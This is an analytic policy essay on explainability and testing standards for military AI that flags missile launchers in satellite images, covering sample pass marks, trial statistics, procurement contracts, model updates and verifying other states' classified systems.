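The UK Ministry of Defence already sorts AI projects by ethical risk and sends the riskiest to its second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. But it rates the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards gets an easier route to approval.

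An output can be used for a more serious decision than originally intended. An analyst may flag a truck in a yard only to get another picture of the yard, but if the flag then enters a target database, later reviewers may assume somebody checked it. The explainability requirement should therefore match the most serious decision the output can inform.

A short explanation is sometimes the right one. Phillips and colleagues cite the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits why forecasters expect a tornado but helps a wide audience act quickly. A ship's crew under attack likewise needs a brief description of the threat, such as "fast, low, closing", more than a heatmap.

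When no adequate explanation is available in time, the safest default for a planned strike is to treat the system's output as a tip. The officer may send a drone to check it or ask for another source, but may not count the output as evidence for the attack. If nothing else supports the strike, it doesn't go ahead.

That default could kill the crew of a ship that has only four seconds to respond. The British directive distinguishes systems that "fail safe" from those that "fail operational", which keep working after a fault. A defensive gun could reasonably keep firing without an explanation if commanders had limited it beforehand to objects heading towards the ship above a certain speed, in an area closed to civilian aircraft.

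A time-based exemption would also invite abuse. A headquarters that decides to process 5,000 targets a day could claim it has no time for explanations, although it created the time shortage itself. The exemption should apply only when the enemy's actions set the deadline.

### A sample standard for the truck

The illustrative standard below covers software that marks missile launchers in satellite pictures, for strikes planned at least an hour ahead. Its thresholds are chosen to show how the parts would work together.

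| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Independent testers show the software 300 pictures from outside its approved conditions, such as snow, orchards and other cameras | It withholds a label every time |
| Faithfulness | Testers scramble the weights, train a copy with a planted mark, and mask the features named in the explanations of 300 alerts | The explanations change after scrambling and identify the planted mark. Masking the named features lowers the score more than masking random patches of the same size in at least 280 alerts |
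| Information on screen | Testers compare 300 screens with the underlying records | Every screen shows the score, its measured hit rate, the next two labels, and the date of every source |
| Operators | Twenty officers chosen at random review 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong | They reject at least 59 of the 100 wrong outputs and no more than 27 of the 1,900 right ones |
| Readable alternative | Another team builds a readable model from the same data | The army chooses the readable model if its accuracy is within two percentage points |
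| Record for investigators | Testers pick 20 past cases and try to reconstruct them | They recover the picture, the exact model, everything on the screen, how long the officer looked at it, the other evidence, the officer's own reason, and the decision |

The masking test is fair only if the supplier has trained the classifier on partly masked pictures, so the contract should require this. If the tube is the brightest object in the picture, masking it may lower the score more than masking a random patch would, simply because it changes the picture more. Testers could instead compare each feature with patches of similar brightness.

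The record does not depend on the explanation the software generates for its output, which level 4 of the draft IEEE standard would log. Staff should also add what the object turned out to be, whenever this becomes known, because those results show whether the displayed hit rate is still accurate.

A system that passed would still pose considerable risk. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are wrong and officers catch half of the errors, they still approve 25 wrong alerts. The sample standard therefore still requires independent evidence before any strike. A standard that allowed an attack based on the software's output alone would need much higher pass marks.

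### What 300 trials can show

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If a system fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1%,

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

so a system that bad would pass only about one time in 20. No failures in 300 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

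The test can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers can reject fewer good systems by running more trials and allowing a few failures. Each row below supports the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
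| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |
| 4 | 920 | 96% |

Testers have to fix these numbers in advance and count every attempt. If a system fails on 1% of pictures and its supplier can take the 300-picture test ten times, with fresh pictures each time, the supplier has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The trials also have to be independent, and pictures of the same truck are not. With $m$ pictures of each truck and a correlation $\rho$ between results for the same truck, $n$ pictures are worth roughly

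$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If testers took 30 pictures of each of ten trucks and the correlation was 0.5, their 300 pictures would be worth about 19. A perfect result would then support a failure rate below only about 14%.

The result applies only to conditions like those tested, in the same proportions. A system could score perfectly on 290 pictures of snow and ten of orchards and still have a 26% failure rate in orchards. No test sample can include camouflage that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

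The other pass marks follow the same logic. Officers whose true rate of catching errors is half would reach 59 out of 100 less than 5% of the time, so a score of 59 supports a true rate above half. Likewise, 27 wrong rejections in 1,900 support a true rate below 2%, and 20 failures in 300 masking tests support one below 10%. But the officers' 2,000 judgments come from only 20 people, so they are not all independent. If some officers are much more careful than others, the army needs to test more people to be equally sure.

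### Contracts, reviews and updates

A standard has little force if it is introduced only after the software is finished. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) points out that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) argues that states can use procurement to carry out their commitments on responsible AI, but only if they structure it for that purpose. It recommends that states publish clear expectations for suppliers.

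For the truck classifier, the contract would have to give testers the weights, the training method and enough data to train a copy with a planted mark. It could also let the army withhold part of the payment until the system passed. The British directive only recommends considering access to data, algorithms and models in contracts. A supplier of a closed language model may refuse such access at any price. The army could then restrict that model to uses where people can undo a mistake.

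Even compulsory rules are hard to enforce without records. The same directive requires staff to label documents and images made with AI. Yet Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom of information request that the ministry doesn't centrally track AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output. Staff may be labelling everything correctly, but the ministry would have difficulty showing it. The directive's cover note also calls many of the requirements an "aiming point", because the supporting tools are unfinished.

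In the United States, the test results could serve several reviews. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish among testing, the senior review under Directive 3000.09, and the legal review of whether a weapon could be used lawfully, which has been Pentagon policy since 1974. All three draw on the same evidence. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end.

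Consulting advisers during design would probably catch problems while they are still cheap to fix. However, consultation would be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could avoid it. Advisers who helped shape a design might also be reluctant to fail it later, so different people should run the final tests.

Updates are harder to handle than first approval. Small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are difficult to interpret, and Wood and Hamilton note that retesting can take longer than building the next version. The European Defence Agency describes a case where an enemy covers its missile batteries with vegetation during the night. An aircraft's software no longer detects them, and the air force wants a retrained model by morning. Repeating the whole approval process would take too long, and the agency writes that new approaches "need to be invented".

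Part of the answer could be to schedule each test according to how long it takes. A computer can repeat the limits and masking tests overnight after every change to the weights. The operator test takes weeks, so the army could repeat it once a year and whenever the screen or the pattern of errors changes noticeably. The British directive requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a model trained to detect launchers behind branches may lose its ability to recognise one on bare ground. Testers would also need new pictures, since developers gradually fit their models to any set they see repeatedly.

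The shortage of new pictures is a harder problem. By morning the air force might have 12 independent pictures of batteries under branches. Even if the model got all 12 right, that would be evidence only that its failure rate is below about 22%. The air force could still use the new model to decide where to look, and wait for more evidence before using it to support a strike.

### Another state's classified systems

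All of these checks assume that the tester works for the buyer. A treaty partner would have to verify software that it might not be allowed to see. Inspectors can count missiles in satellite images, but they can't see a model's weights that way, and an army can copy or replace a model in minutes.

A state could let inspectors run their own pictures through its classifier on a sealed machine and see only whether it passed. That would protect the model's weights, but the state could present a better model than the one it uses. Inspectors could detect the switch by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's file, but only if they could also examine weapons in service. Even then, the next overnight update would change the fingerprint. Repeated tests would also teach inspectors which pictures fool the classifier, which would give the state a good reason to refuse.

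Allies have more leverage over one another than rivals do. British officials must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before they use it, so they can reject a system that comes without evidence that it does. Rivals could exchange descriptions of their testing procedures and agree to keep records of strikes, but neither could confirm that the other's classifier had passed a faithfulness test.
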